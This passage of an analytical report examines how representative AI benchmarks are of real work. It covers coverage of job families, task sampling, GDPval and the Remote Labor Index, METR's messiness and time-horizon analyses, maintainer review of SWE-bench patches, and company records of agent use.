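$$c(\mathcal{E},T) = \frac{|\varphi(\mathcal{E})|}{|\mathcal{P}(T)|}$$

where $\varphi(\mathcal{E})$ is the set of branches to which GPT-5 assigned at least one of the tasks, and $\mathcal{P}(T)$ is the set of all branches.

Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain taxonomy and 85.4% of the skill taxonomy, which correspond to 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities. The domain figures for the individual benchmarks are also all multiples of 1/23, so Wang and colleagues seem to have counted whole job families rather than the hundreds of occupations inside them. The share of occupations covered could be much lower than 56.5%.

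The tasks are also very unevenly spread over the families that are covered. They fall overwhelmingly into the computer and mathematical family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. It's no surprise that agents without bodies rarely get tested on physical work, but some fields that people mostly do at a computer are nearly absent too:

| Job family | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
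|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

The last column gives shares of 19,179 examples, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how they got that number from 10,288 tasks. Perhaps they counted a task once for each family it belongs to. If the total is right, the 43 benchmarks together contain only about 58 legal examples.

Among the skills, "getting information" and "working with computers" dominate the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues object that these two activities account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, after weighting each occupation by how important the activity is to it. But if the shares of all 41 activities add up to 100%, the average share is 2.4%, so almost any activity would look small. Their more worrying finding is that benchmarks barely touch interaction with other people, which is one of the four broad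 categories and part of most jobs.

### Is convenience the reason?

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", saying that builders favour fields where it is easy to write instructions and verify results. This is plausible, because the filters described in the previous section would produce the same pattern. Their data on where the tasks are fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because Wang and colleagues did not measure how hard it is to write or score tasks in each field.

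Other explanations fit the same data. Benchmark builders tend to be computer scientists, who know what a realistic programming task looks like but would have to hire a lawyer to write a legal one. Some may test programming because they care about it most. For example, someone worried about AI automating AI research would choose programming tasks even if legal tasks were just as easy to score. Wang and colleagues point out that software is useful in many fields, so progress in programming could speed up other work.

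Benchmarks can also leave out work for privacy reasons. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made of freelance projects, excluded most legal work because of concerns about personal information. People judged the results, so the legal work can't have been left out because a program couldn't score it.

Part of the gap also comes from the choice of benchmarks. Wang and colleagues included only benchmarks that test agents, which leaves out tests of single steps such as classifying a document. They say that single-step tests already cover many of the neglected fields well.

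Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people to rate how easily a program could check each occupation's typical output, without telling them how many benchmark tasks the occupation has. If benchmark builders choose tasks for convenience, the ratings should predict the number of tasks even among occupations the builders know equally well. Records of which tasks builders considered and dropped, and why, would be better evidence.

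The reason benchmarks neglect some work matters if we want to know whether anyone cherry-picked. To estimate the size of the selection bias, we need to know how well models do on the missing work, and counting tasks doesn't measure that. If benchmarks neglect a field in which models do unusually well, adding it would raise the score. The fact that only 1.4% of examples concern management isn't evidence that management is harder for models than programming, though it may well be.

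### Why coverage is a weak measure

On this measure, a single task is enough to cover a whole category, so a suite with one contract to review and 999 programming problems gets the same credit for covering legal work as a suite with 500 of each.

High domain coverage doesn't guarantee that a benchmark represents real work well. In Wang and colleagues' results, ColBench's roughly 20,000 tasks fall into 10 of the 23 job families, while TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks fall into only 7, so ColBench would be the more representative of the two by domain coverage alone. Yet Wang and colleagues criticise automatically generated benchmarks such as ColBench for capturing only simplified fragments of real work, and cite TheAgentCompany's human-written tasks as a better example.

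The categories can also be too broad to be informative. Mazeika and colleagues chose not to use O\*NET's activities for their benchmark because even the most detailed ones include generic items such as "Retrieve information from electronic sources", which almost any task at a computer involves. Since the skill taxonomy uses a coarser level of the same scheme, benchmarks could reach 85.4% coverage without testing much of what distinguishes one job from another.

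A field with many tasks may still be represented by its easiest ones. Wang and colleagues looked into this by splitting records of agents' attempts into small steps and using the number of steps as a measure of complexity. Implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm, for instance, has a complexity of 14. Outside computing, business and office work, most fields had few or no tasks with a complexity above 6. In software engineering, where there are enough complex tasks to compare, success rates dropped sharply as complexity rose. If the same happens in other fields, a suite that samples only their short tasks will overstate how well models do there. (The measure itself is rough. When the researchers asked a language model to compare tasks at neighbouring levels, it judged the supposedly more complex one to be more complex 82.6% of the time.)

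Estimates of coverage can also include work that a task asks for but its tests don't check. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software tasks. The task asks the model to write a script that uploads a given file of user records to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and that a correctly formatted, non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. The researchers wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded made-up users, one uploaded only the first record, and one scrambled the email addresses. All three passed every test. A mapping based only on the instructions would count this task as record-keeping, even though a model can pass it by uploading false or incomplete records.

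Hua and colleagues then read the test code for all 25 public tasks of the same type. In 13 of them, a model could change content it should have copied from the source and still pass. They confirmed this by running scripts for two of the tasks and judged the rest from the code. One task was to archive records from a ticketing system. A script that never contacted the system and uploaded an empty table passed all 14 tests.

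They propose that benchmark builders report four things about their tasks:

- the activity that the task represents, from a list of 18 that they derived from O\*NET, such as analysis, troubleshooting or record-keeping;
- the conditions of the test, including the materials and tools the model gets and the point in the workflow where it starts;
- the product that the next person or system needs;
- the parts of that product that the score depends on.

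This would let readers see where the tested work stops, though it wouldn't make a suite representative. Hua and colleagues also distinguish between a test that fails to check something the task asked for, which is a flaw, and one that leaves out later steps outside its stated scope, such as getting a document signed off. In the second case the score can be sound, as long as readers don't take it as evidence about the whole job.

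Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If a suite has no tasks from a job family, reweighting its results can't show how models would do there. A suite that covers the family has at least one relevant result, though it may be unrepresentative.

### How builders draw their samples

Whether a suite represents a field depends mostly on how the builder chose tasks within it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed this as part of a study of construct validity, which is the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing it is meant to measure. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts read the 445 papers that introduced a relevant language-model benchmark. Many benchmarks combined several ways of choosing items:

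| How the builders chose items | Only this way | At least partly this way |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience: they took datasets that were readily available | 12.3% | 39.3% |
| Targeted: they defined a space of tasks and deliberately picked items from it | 17.5% | 55.2% |
| Criterion: they applied fixed rules to a larger collection | 10.8% | 46.2% |
| Random: they defined a space of tasks and drew items by chance | 7.0% | 17.1% |

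The 39.3% is the sum of the 12.3% that relied on convenience alone and "another 27.0%" that used it in part. Elsewhere Bean and colleagues give 27.0% as the overall share, so the sum may be too high. The other figures are also approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

Choosing benchmark questions for convenience can bias a score in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Language models struggle with larger numbers, so a model's score on these questions would overstate how well it solves the same kind of problem when the numbers are larger.

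Only about 31 of the 445 benchmarks relied on random sampling alone, and even a random sample represents the list it was drawn from, which may not represent real work. One of Bean and colleagues' examples of random sampling is a benchmark that drew pieces of informal text from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and asked models to rewrite them as academic prose. It could measure how well models rewrite such texts, but not how well they would do an academic's job. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

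The review leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review, including some of the most ambitious attempts to test models on real work.

### Suites that start from paid work

A benchmark builder can start from work that somebody has paid for, so that buyers decide what counts as a task. OpenAI has made two such suites. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes SWE-Lancer, which consists of programming jobs from the freelance site Upwork. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of occupations. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, also uses freelance work, but most of it isn't programming.

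| | SWE-Lancer | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Software jobs on Upwork | Tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work | Finished projects, mostly from Upwork freelancers |
| Size | Over 1,400 tasks with total pay of $1 million | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, 10 of them public |
| Main exclusions | Work outside software | Physical work; communication with others; unwritten knowledge; personal data; proprietary software | Physical work; teamwork; contact with clients; results that take time to judge; most legal work; content writing |
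| First result | The best models failed most tasks (early 2025) | Graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's results as good as an expert's or better (September 2025) | The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects to a professional's standard (October 2025) |

All three results come from models that AI companies have since replaced with much stronger ones, so the results are better evidence about the suites than about what AI can do now.

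#### What the price of a task tells us

The price of each SWE-Lancer task seems a natural measure of how much the task matters. According to Kwa, OpenAI observed that price did not correlate with models' success on the suite. If so, weighting the tasks by price would leave the score about the same, and a builder who favoured well-paid jobs would not have biased the score. Price would also be a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model.

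On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. The other agents' shares of the money were also lower than their shares of the projects. This is weak evidence that cheap projects are easier, because Manus completed about six projects, the others completed fewer, and a few very expensive projects make up much of the total value.

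#### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations by rule, starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. This is a far better sampling frame than most benchmarks have, though it leaves out smaller sectors and occupations with lower total wages.

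The choice of tasks within an occupation was less systematic. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation and matched them to O\*NET's lists to ensure variety. In Wang and colleagues' mapping, GDPval has the highest coverage of any single benchmark. It covers 24 of the 41 activities and 11 of the 23 job families, the same number of families as GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants. Patwardhan and colleagues count 26 activities themselves, so the language model's sorting was at least close on the total.

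Experts gave the tasks an average of 4.43 out of 5 for how well they represented their occupations. But a set of typical tasks can still be unrepresentative of the job as a whole. An accountant may consider a spreadsheet task entirely typical and still spend half the week on phone calls, which the suite excludes.

GDPval also gives the model full instructions and a single attempt. OpenAI tested how much the instructions matter by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find a figure in the attached files. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Models also did worse on tasks that took the experts longer. Both results suggest that GDPval's score is too high as a measure of whole jobs, in which people often have to find out what the task is before starting.

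#### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues began with Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that didn't suit a benchmark, which left 43. They advertised for freelancers in each of the 43 and bought samples of their past work. The final set, chosen after several rounds of review, covers 23 of the 64 categories. It includes animation, architecture, product design, audio production and data analysis.

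Many of the exclusions resemble GDPval's and probably raise the score. An agent never has to ask a client what they meant, for example. But Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of the projects, which would therefore "not provide much information". They chose these exclusions because of the result they expected, which is cherry-picking in the strict sense, although they disclosed it and had a practical reason. It makes AI look worse. (They did not remove individual projects from other categories for being too easy.)

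To see how much this could matter, suppose that writing makes up 10% of remote freelance work and that an agent can do 50% of it. If the agent completes 2.5% of everything else, its overall rate is 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 7.3%. That is still low, but it is nearly three times the published 2.5%. The 10% and 50% are invented, and Mazeika and colleagues don't give the numbers needed to replace them.

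#### One model, two very different scores

GPT-5 had a 39.0% win rate against human experts on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both suites are based on paid work and rely on human judges, and the results came out about a month apart.

A more lenient standard on GDPval is unlikely to explain the difference. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often judged its work acceptable but the human's better. GDPval counts such work as a failure.

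The kind of work probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Their own projects include videos, 3D models and games, which require an agent to look at or listen to what it has made. Some agents failed in crude ways, such as delivering an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Most of the agents' successes were in audio, images, report writing and data visualisation. The projects also take longer, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work, compared with 5 hours for GDPval's public tasks.

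People can cite the Remote Labor Index to argue that benchmarks overstate AI's ability at real work, or GDPval to argue that they don't. Neither suite measures performance on real work in general, because the two sample different parts of it and leave out much of the rest.

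## Do models do worse, or improve more slowly, on messier test tasks?

Benchmark builders can't measure how models do on work they left out, but they can compare results within a suite, because some tasks are messier than others and so more like ordinary work. If models do worse on the messier tasks, the suite's score probably overstates how well they do ordinary work. If models also improve more slowly on those tasks, the suite probably overstates the rate of progress.

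### How METR rated its tasks

Kwa and colleagues made this comparison in the original time-horizon paper. They listed 16 features that they expected to make real tasks harder than the ones in their suite, and to affect how well models do. These are four of them:

- The task comes from a real problem or stands for one, and nobody has cut it down to an easier part.
- Success depends on making good use of something that runs out, such as a limited number of guesses.
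- The model can't easily get back to the starting point after a wrong turn.
- A fairly weak practitioner would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake, in the first half of the work, that permanently lowers the score.

Other features include a novel situation, a changing environment, and real-time coordination. Two contractors and a researcher recorded which features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, and a task's messiness score was the number of features recorded. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8.

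Longer tasks tended to be messier, so a simple comparison would partly have measured the effect of length. Kwa and colleagues therefore predicted each task's success rate from its length, subtracted that from the actual rate, and looked at how the difference varied with messiness. Average success fell by about 8.1 percentage points for each extra point of messiness. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain, so other factors account for most of the difference in how hard models find tasks of the same length.

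### How much the drop matters

If a model succeeds on half of the tasks of some length, it would succeed on about 42% of tasks that are the same length but one point messier. This eight-point drop multiplies its odds of success by 0.72. With $\beta = 1$, as in the earlier examples, the horizon shrinks by the same factor, making it 28% shorter.

Kwa and colleagues estimate that a task like writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 for messiness, depending on the details, which is about 6 to 12 points above the suite's average. If each point cut the odds of success by the same factor, a model's horizon would be 7 to 50 times shorter on such tasks than on typical tasks in the suite. This range is only a rough guide to how large the effect could be, because no task in the suite scored more than 8 and the calculation extrapolates well beyond the data.

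The 8.1-point figure is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues warn that they probably overstate how much messiness hurts performance, because they picked features they thought would be hard for models at the time. They also expect adjustments for messiness to work less well for models released long before or after the analysis.

On the other hand, their method may understate the effect. Messier tasks are also longer, so the prediction from length already includes some of the effect of messiness, and subtracting the prediction removes that part. In a simple linear model, if the correlation between length and messiness were 0.5, the method would find only three quarters of the true effect, and the true drop would be about 11 points rather than 8.

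Kwa and colleagues also looked at how models failed. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the model to guess a hidden function when every test of a guess was costly. In another task, the instructions mentioned a file that documented an interface, but models typically guessed how the interface worked and read the file only after an error. When given a file in an unknown text encoding, even the best models tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that would have identified it. In all these cases the model had to find something out before it could do the work, which a task with complete instructions rarely requires.

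### Did models improve more slowly on the messier tasks?

Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a less messy group. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. The researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

The choice of features makes this result somewhat more convincing. A researcher who lists what models struggle with in 2025 will tend to leave out problems that models had in 2023 but no longer have. That should make progress on the messier tasks look slow, yet models improved about as much on them as on the less messy ones.

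The comparison is still crude. Very few short tasks had high messiness scores, so the messier group of tasks under an hour can't have been very messy. Equal gains in percentage points also don't imply equal growth in time horizons. Suppose that success on the less messy tasks rose from 50% to 90%, and on the messier ones from 30% to 70%. With $\beta = 1$, the horizon for the less messy tasks would have grown ninefold, and the horizon for the messier ones only about 5.4-fold. If the less messy tasks had instead gone from 30% to 70% and the messier ones from 10% to 50%, the horizon for the messier tasks would have grown faster. The result is good evidence that progress on messier tasks hasn't stalled, but weak evidence that the doubling times are the same.

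The RE-Bench tasks are open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a training script run as fast as possible. OpenAI's o1 succeeded on 7% of attempts at them and its successor, o3, on 40%, while their success rate on HCAST rose from 54% to 65%. This suggests that models can improve quickly on open-ended work, at least when they can easily measure how well they are doing, as they can with a script's running time. But there are only seven of these tasks, and they provide little evidence about work in which nobody can measure success until much later.

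### How messy are METR's messier tasks?

Witkin calls METR's tasks contrived and unrealistic, and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. On this view, comparing the messier tasks with the rest doesn't help much, because both groups are tidy compared with real jobs. METR's ratings support this, since no task had more than half of the 16 messiness features.

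This matters most if the features make each other harder to handle. An unclear request or a ban on second attempts does little harm on its own, but a model that faces both has to work out what the client wants before it acts. Models might improve steadily on tasks with two or five of the features while making almost no progress on tasks with twelve.

Some features of real work are missing from the suite altogether. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals can change as people work, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. Splitting a suite into groups can't reveal anything about a feature that none of its tasks have.

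Kwa and colleagues at METR report little evidence of slower trends on the somewhat more realistic tasks they tried. But they concede that the trend could still be meaningfully slower on the tasks an AI would need to do to automate software engineers' jobs, and that accurate forecasts may require benchmarks built specifically to be more realistic.

The remaining dispute is over how much to infer from the tasks that METR did test. If progress slows gradually as tasks get messier, METR should have seen some of the slowdown when it compared the two groups, and it is reassuring that it didn't. Witkin therefore goes too far in treating the results as almost worthless. But they can't rule out that progress stalls only when many messiness features occur together, because METR's comparison would have missed a stall of that kind.

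### Short tasks that models found hard

A model might fail a short task for reasons other than messiness. Nearly all the tasks in the original study came from software and research, a limitation that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) addressed. It found, as mentioned earlier, that models have similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

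Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an example from OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People succeeded on about 73% of the tasks, in a median time of about 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time succeeded on a little over 40%. This fits METR's estimate reasonably well. Kwa and colleagues estimated o3's software horizon at about 110 minutes, and a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter would be between one and three minutes. AI companies have released much stronger models since, so the OSWorld result illustrates how uneven models' abilities can be, but doesn't show what they can do today.

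The OSWorld tasks are simple for people, so their difficulty for models can't have come mainly from unclear goals or mistakes with serious consequences. A text-only suite could therefore become much messier and still overstate how well models use computers.

Models can also do much better than their software horizon suggests. Epoch AI notes that they can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. It concludes that time horizons can vary by many orders of magnitude between tasks, and that we shouldn't be surprised if AI hasn't yet automated some tasks that take people much less than an hour. METR likewise expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

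A single horizon is therefore little help in judging whether AI can do a particular job. But METR found similar exponential trends in the other domains it examined. The gap of 40 to 100 times for computer use is five to seven doublings. If the trend holds there, models would reach a given horizon on computer tasks three to four years after reaching it on software tasks, at the original rate of one doubling every seven months. At one doubling every four months, the delay would be about two years.

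The similar trends make it less likely that METR happened to pick the one field where models are improving fast. They are weak evidence against the possibility that models improve faster on any task a program can score, because a mathematics problem with a known answer is at least as easy to score as a programming task. If training on checkable tasks speeds up improvement in both fields, the two trends could match and still overstate how fast models improve at other work.

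### What happens when people review the work

Researchers can find out how much automatic scoring matters by asking people to judge work that a program has already scored. METR has done this several times, always on software tasks.

METR first tried this in the original paper, with the five issues from its own repository described earlier, one of which it split in two to make six tasks. The repository's maintainers scored each solution from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (can be merged as it is). On four of the six tasks, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all scored zero or very close to it. On the other two, o1 averaged 0.875 and 0.85. Six tasks are too few to show how much automatic scoring matters.

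METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. AI agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it stood, because it lacked adequate tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was of poor quality. METR concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how well agents do on real work, but warned readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously because the study was small.

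#### The SWE-bench patches

In a larger study published in March 2026, METR (2026) compared the automatic scores on SWE-bench Verified with maintainers' decisions on whether to merge each patch, or proposed change. According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's repositories reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would not have merged about half of the patches that had passed the tests.

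The maintainers rejected patches for several reasons, including poor code quality and damage to unrelated code. The Decoder reports a more basic problem with many of the rejected patches, which passed the tests but did not fix the fault they were meant to fix. This goes further than the 2025 study, in which much of the code worked and the problems were with everything around it.

Maintainers also reject some human work, so METR mixed in human-written patches that were known to be good, and the maintainers reviewed them without knowing which were which. All the human patches passed the automatic tests, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them, according to LeadDev, a publication for software managers. To allow for this, METR divided the maintainers' approval rate for AI patches by 68%.

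Suppose maintainers approve 34% of the AI patches that pass the tests. Dividing this by the human baseline of 68% gives an adjusted rate of 50%, so half of the AI patches are about as acceptable as human ones. Without the baseline, two thirds of them would seem unacceptable.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally likely to turn down a good patch whoever wrote it, and that they never approve a bad one. If $m$ is the share of AI patches that are really good enough, and $a$ is the chance that a maintainer approves a bad one, the approval rate is

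$$0.68\,m + a\,(1-m)$$

With an approval rate of 34% and $a = 0$, $m$ is 50%. If maintainers approve one bad patch in ten, $m$ falls to about 41%. The adjusted figure could therefore overstate the AI agents' performance, although a maintainer who is stricter with unfamiliar styles of code would bias it downward.

It is also hard to know how much of the 32% rejection rate for human patches is noise. In METR's experiment with its own repository, Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers' scores for the same solutions correlated at 88–91%, while contractors' scores correlated at 50–60%. People who know a project well can evidently agree about what is good enough, at least in one small repository, though they may all be too strict.

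METR thinks better prompting might help agents get their work past a maintainer, and does not claim that they are incapable of it. An agent that knows a project's formatting rules, for example, can follow them. The study is about how to interpret benchmark scores, and it is the clearest evidence so far that automatic scoring inflates them. It also isolates the effect of scoring unusually well, because the tasks, instructions and patches were the same under automatic scoring and maintainer review. Messier tasks or missing context therefore can't explain the difference, and any bias from them would be additional.

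#### From scores to horizons

Halving a success rate can cut a time horizon by more than half. The table shows the effect for tasks of a single length, again with $\beta = 1$, if human reviewers always reject half of the work that passes the tests. It gives horizons as multiples of the task length.

| | Success by tests | Success by review | Horizon by tests | Horizon by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
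| Older model | 50% | 25% | 1 | 0.33 |
| Newer model | 90% | 45% | 9 | 0.82 |

The horizon measured by tests is three times too long for the older model and eleven times too long for the newer one. Between the two models, it grows ninefold, while the horizon measured by review grows by a factor of about 2.5. So even if reviewers reject a constant share of the work, the error in the horizon can grow, and the measured doubling time will then be too short.

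The example is invented and assumes that maintainers keep rejecting half of the code, whereas a real horizon depends on tasks of many lengths. If newer models write cleaner code, maintainers will reject less of it, and the gap may stay constant or shrink. METR has only weak evidence on this question. According to daily.dev, the study found that quality as judged by maintainers may be improving more slowly than the benchmark scores suggest, but METR is less confident in this finding than in the main one.

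### METR's update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR's suite was so close to saturation that it was hard to say how good the best models were. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the suite's hardest problems. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had really sped up in the preceding months.

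Adding longer tasks helps with this, but METR then has to find out how long people take to do them. When it enlarged the suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues evaluated publicly available models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The update's title mentions both rapid improvement and the growing difficulty of measuring it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the results as mixed. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at programming.

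Two of the tasks tested judgment directly. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks come closer to the work that critics say is missing from benchmarks. A researcher has to decide which experiment is worth running, and may not learn for months whether they chose well. Reinforcement learning is difficult to apply to such decisions, so if training on checkable tasks has inflated METR's other results, models should lag on these tasks. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit the simpler one that designing a useful evaluation is very hard.

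A human baseline would help to separate the two, as it did for the SWE-bench patches. If METR's staff would find one in ten proposals by competent people useful, a batch of 20 AI proposals of the same quality would have a 12% chance of containing no useful ones. If the staff would find half of the human proposals useful, a batch of 20 AI proposals with no useful ones would be overwhelming evidence that the models were worse.

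No program can measure how good a philosophical argument is, so the standard presumably has to come from people. A model might then lose marks for disagreeing with a human consensus that is wrong. This is a familiar problem with judgment tasks, and it makes a low score harder to interpret than a failed test of whether code works.

A verdict of "useful" or "not useful" also gives little information about the rate of progress, because an evaluation that needs a day of repairs gets the same verdict as one that makes no sense. Models could improve steadily for a year without producing an evaluation that METR's staff would use, and then appear to acquire the ability suddenly. A graded score would show the improvement earlier if the graders applied it consistently.

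Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him and that researchers still have much more to do.

### Which results concern the level and which the trend

The evidence on how well models do, as opposed to how fast they improve, is fairly consistent. Models do worse on messier tasks of the same length, much worse when they have to operate a computer by sight, and worse when maintainers judge their code. A reader who takes METR's horizon as the length of ordinary tasks a model can do will usually overestimate the model. The error varies too much for a single correction. It may be close to zero for checkable mathematics problems, and it was around a hundredfold at worst for computer use.

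There is less evidence on whether models improve more slowly on messier tasks, and it is mixed. METR found similar gains on its messier and less messy tasks up to May 2025, and similar growth in other domains. This suggests that progress isn't confined to tidy programming tasks. But the messier tasks were still fairly tidy, and the comparison across domains can't detect a bias shared by all checkable tasks. METR's study of maintainers gives some sign that progress is slower when humans review the work, and Naam argues from companies' internal data that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

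For now, the judgment tasks in METR's November update are evidence only about whether models do worse on messier tasks. To measure how quickly models improve on them, METR would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models, including older ones, and have people score all the results by the same standard.

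## What do records of AI use inside companies show?

AI companies keep records of the work their staff give to AI agents, and OpenAI and Google published figures from theirs in autumn 2026. These records are a useful check on benchmarks because researchers assigned the tasks to get work done, not to make a test. The records therefore include requests that a benchmark builder would have rejected as vague, hard to set up or impossible without knowing the company's code.

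### What researchers choose to delegate

Company records are also a selected sample, because people choose which tasks to give to agents. Here, $s$ in the formula for selection bias is the chance that a researcher delegates a task, and $p$ is still the agent's chance of success. If researchers can predict to some extent what agents will do well, they delegate the promising tasks and keep the rest, so the logged success rate is higher than it would be if they delegated everything. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what coding agents wrote for the company's researchers up to August.

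Researchers also change what they delegate as agents improve. Suppose they always hand over tasks they think an agent has about a 60% chance of completing. Better agents then get harder tasks, and the logged success rate stays at about 60% however fast the agents improve. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

Running many agents at once may make researchers less selective about the tasks they assign. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at a time and more than a tenth ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. A researcher with only one agent has good reason to choose its task carefully, while a researcher with 16 can give some of them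 tasks that are unlikely to succeed. If so, a rise in recorded failures would partly reflect riskier requests.

These users are also unusual. They work for the company that makes the agents, some use models it hasn't released, and the median researcher's usage in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. Their records are evidence about AI research at a leading company, but only indirect evidence about other software work, let alone law or management.

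### OpenAI's figures

In its September report, OpenAI sorted researchers' requests by the estimated time a human would take and used an AI agent to classify the outcomes. These task times are estimates, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, extends the figures to October. Its main result is that agents' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

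Success varied widely with the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

In broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure between August and October. Some of the variation may come from task length, since answering a question usually takes less time than writing serving code. But a benchmark of monitoring tasks would give a very different impression of the same agents than a benchmark of serving code, even if both sets of tasks came straight from OpenAI's records.

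#### Has the mix of work changed?

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The table shows how large this effect could be. If researchers had delegated only serving code in March, with 25% success, and had switched 39% of their requests to monitoring by October, with 79% success, the overall rate would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

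The real mix surely changed less than this, but some of the change was in this direction. OpenAI reported in September that the use of agents for technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table, grew notably between January and August. It measured use by the amount of text agents produced, not the number of tasks. It also found that researchers were delegating more high-level work, which probably pulled the success rate down. OpenAI could separate the effect of better agents from that of a changed mix by publishing success rates for each kind of work in both months and weighting them all by the March mix.

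#### What counts as success?

OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks whose outcomes the classifier couldn't determine. If it had left out a fifth of the tasks and counted 46% of the rest as successes, the true success rate across all tasks could have been anywhere from 37% to 57%.

The tasks left out because their outcomes are unclear probably aren't typical. It is much easier to tell whether a training run started than whether an analysis pointed a project in the right direction. Leaving out unclear outcomes therefore brings back some of the bias that automatic scoring gives benchmarks. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers say that agents still lack research taste and produce sloppy work that needs close checking. This fits METR's results on judgment tasks, but a success rate that leaves out unclear outcomes would capture little of these weaknesses.

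In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI describes the November figures as tasks that agents completed on their own, and Naam says the company had updated its method. Combining the two sets of figures into one trend may therefore mix assisted and unassisted successes.

### Google's figures

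Google published its figures in October with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but finds that some parts of it are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

Another iXBT article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. But in September engineers delegated only 11.9% of pull requests entirely to agents, up from 7.5% in April. People still had to edit about 88% of the changes, which appears to be the remainder after subtracting the 11.9%.

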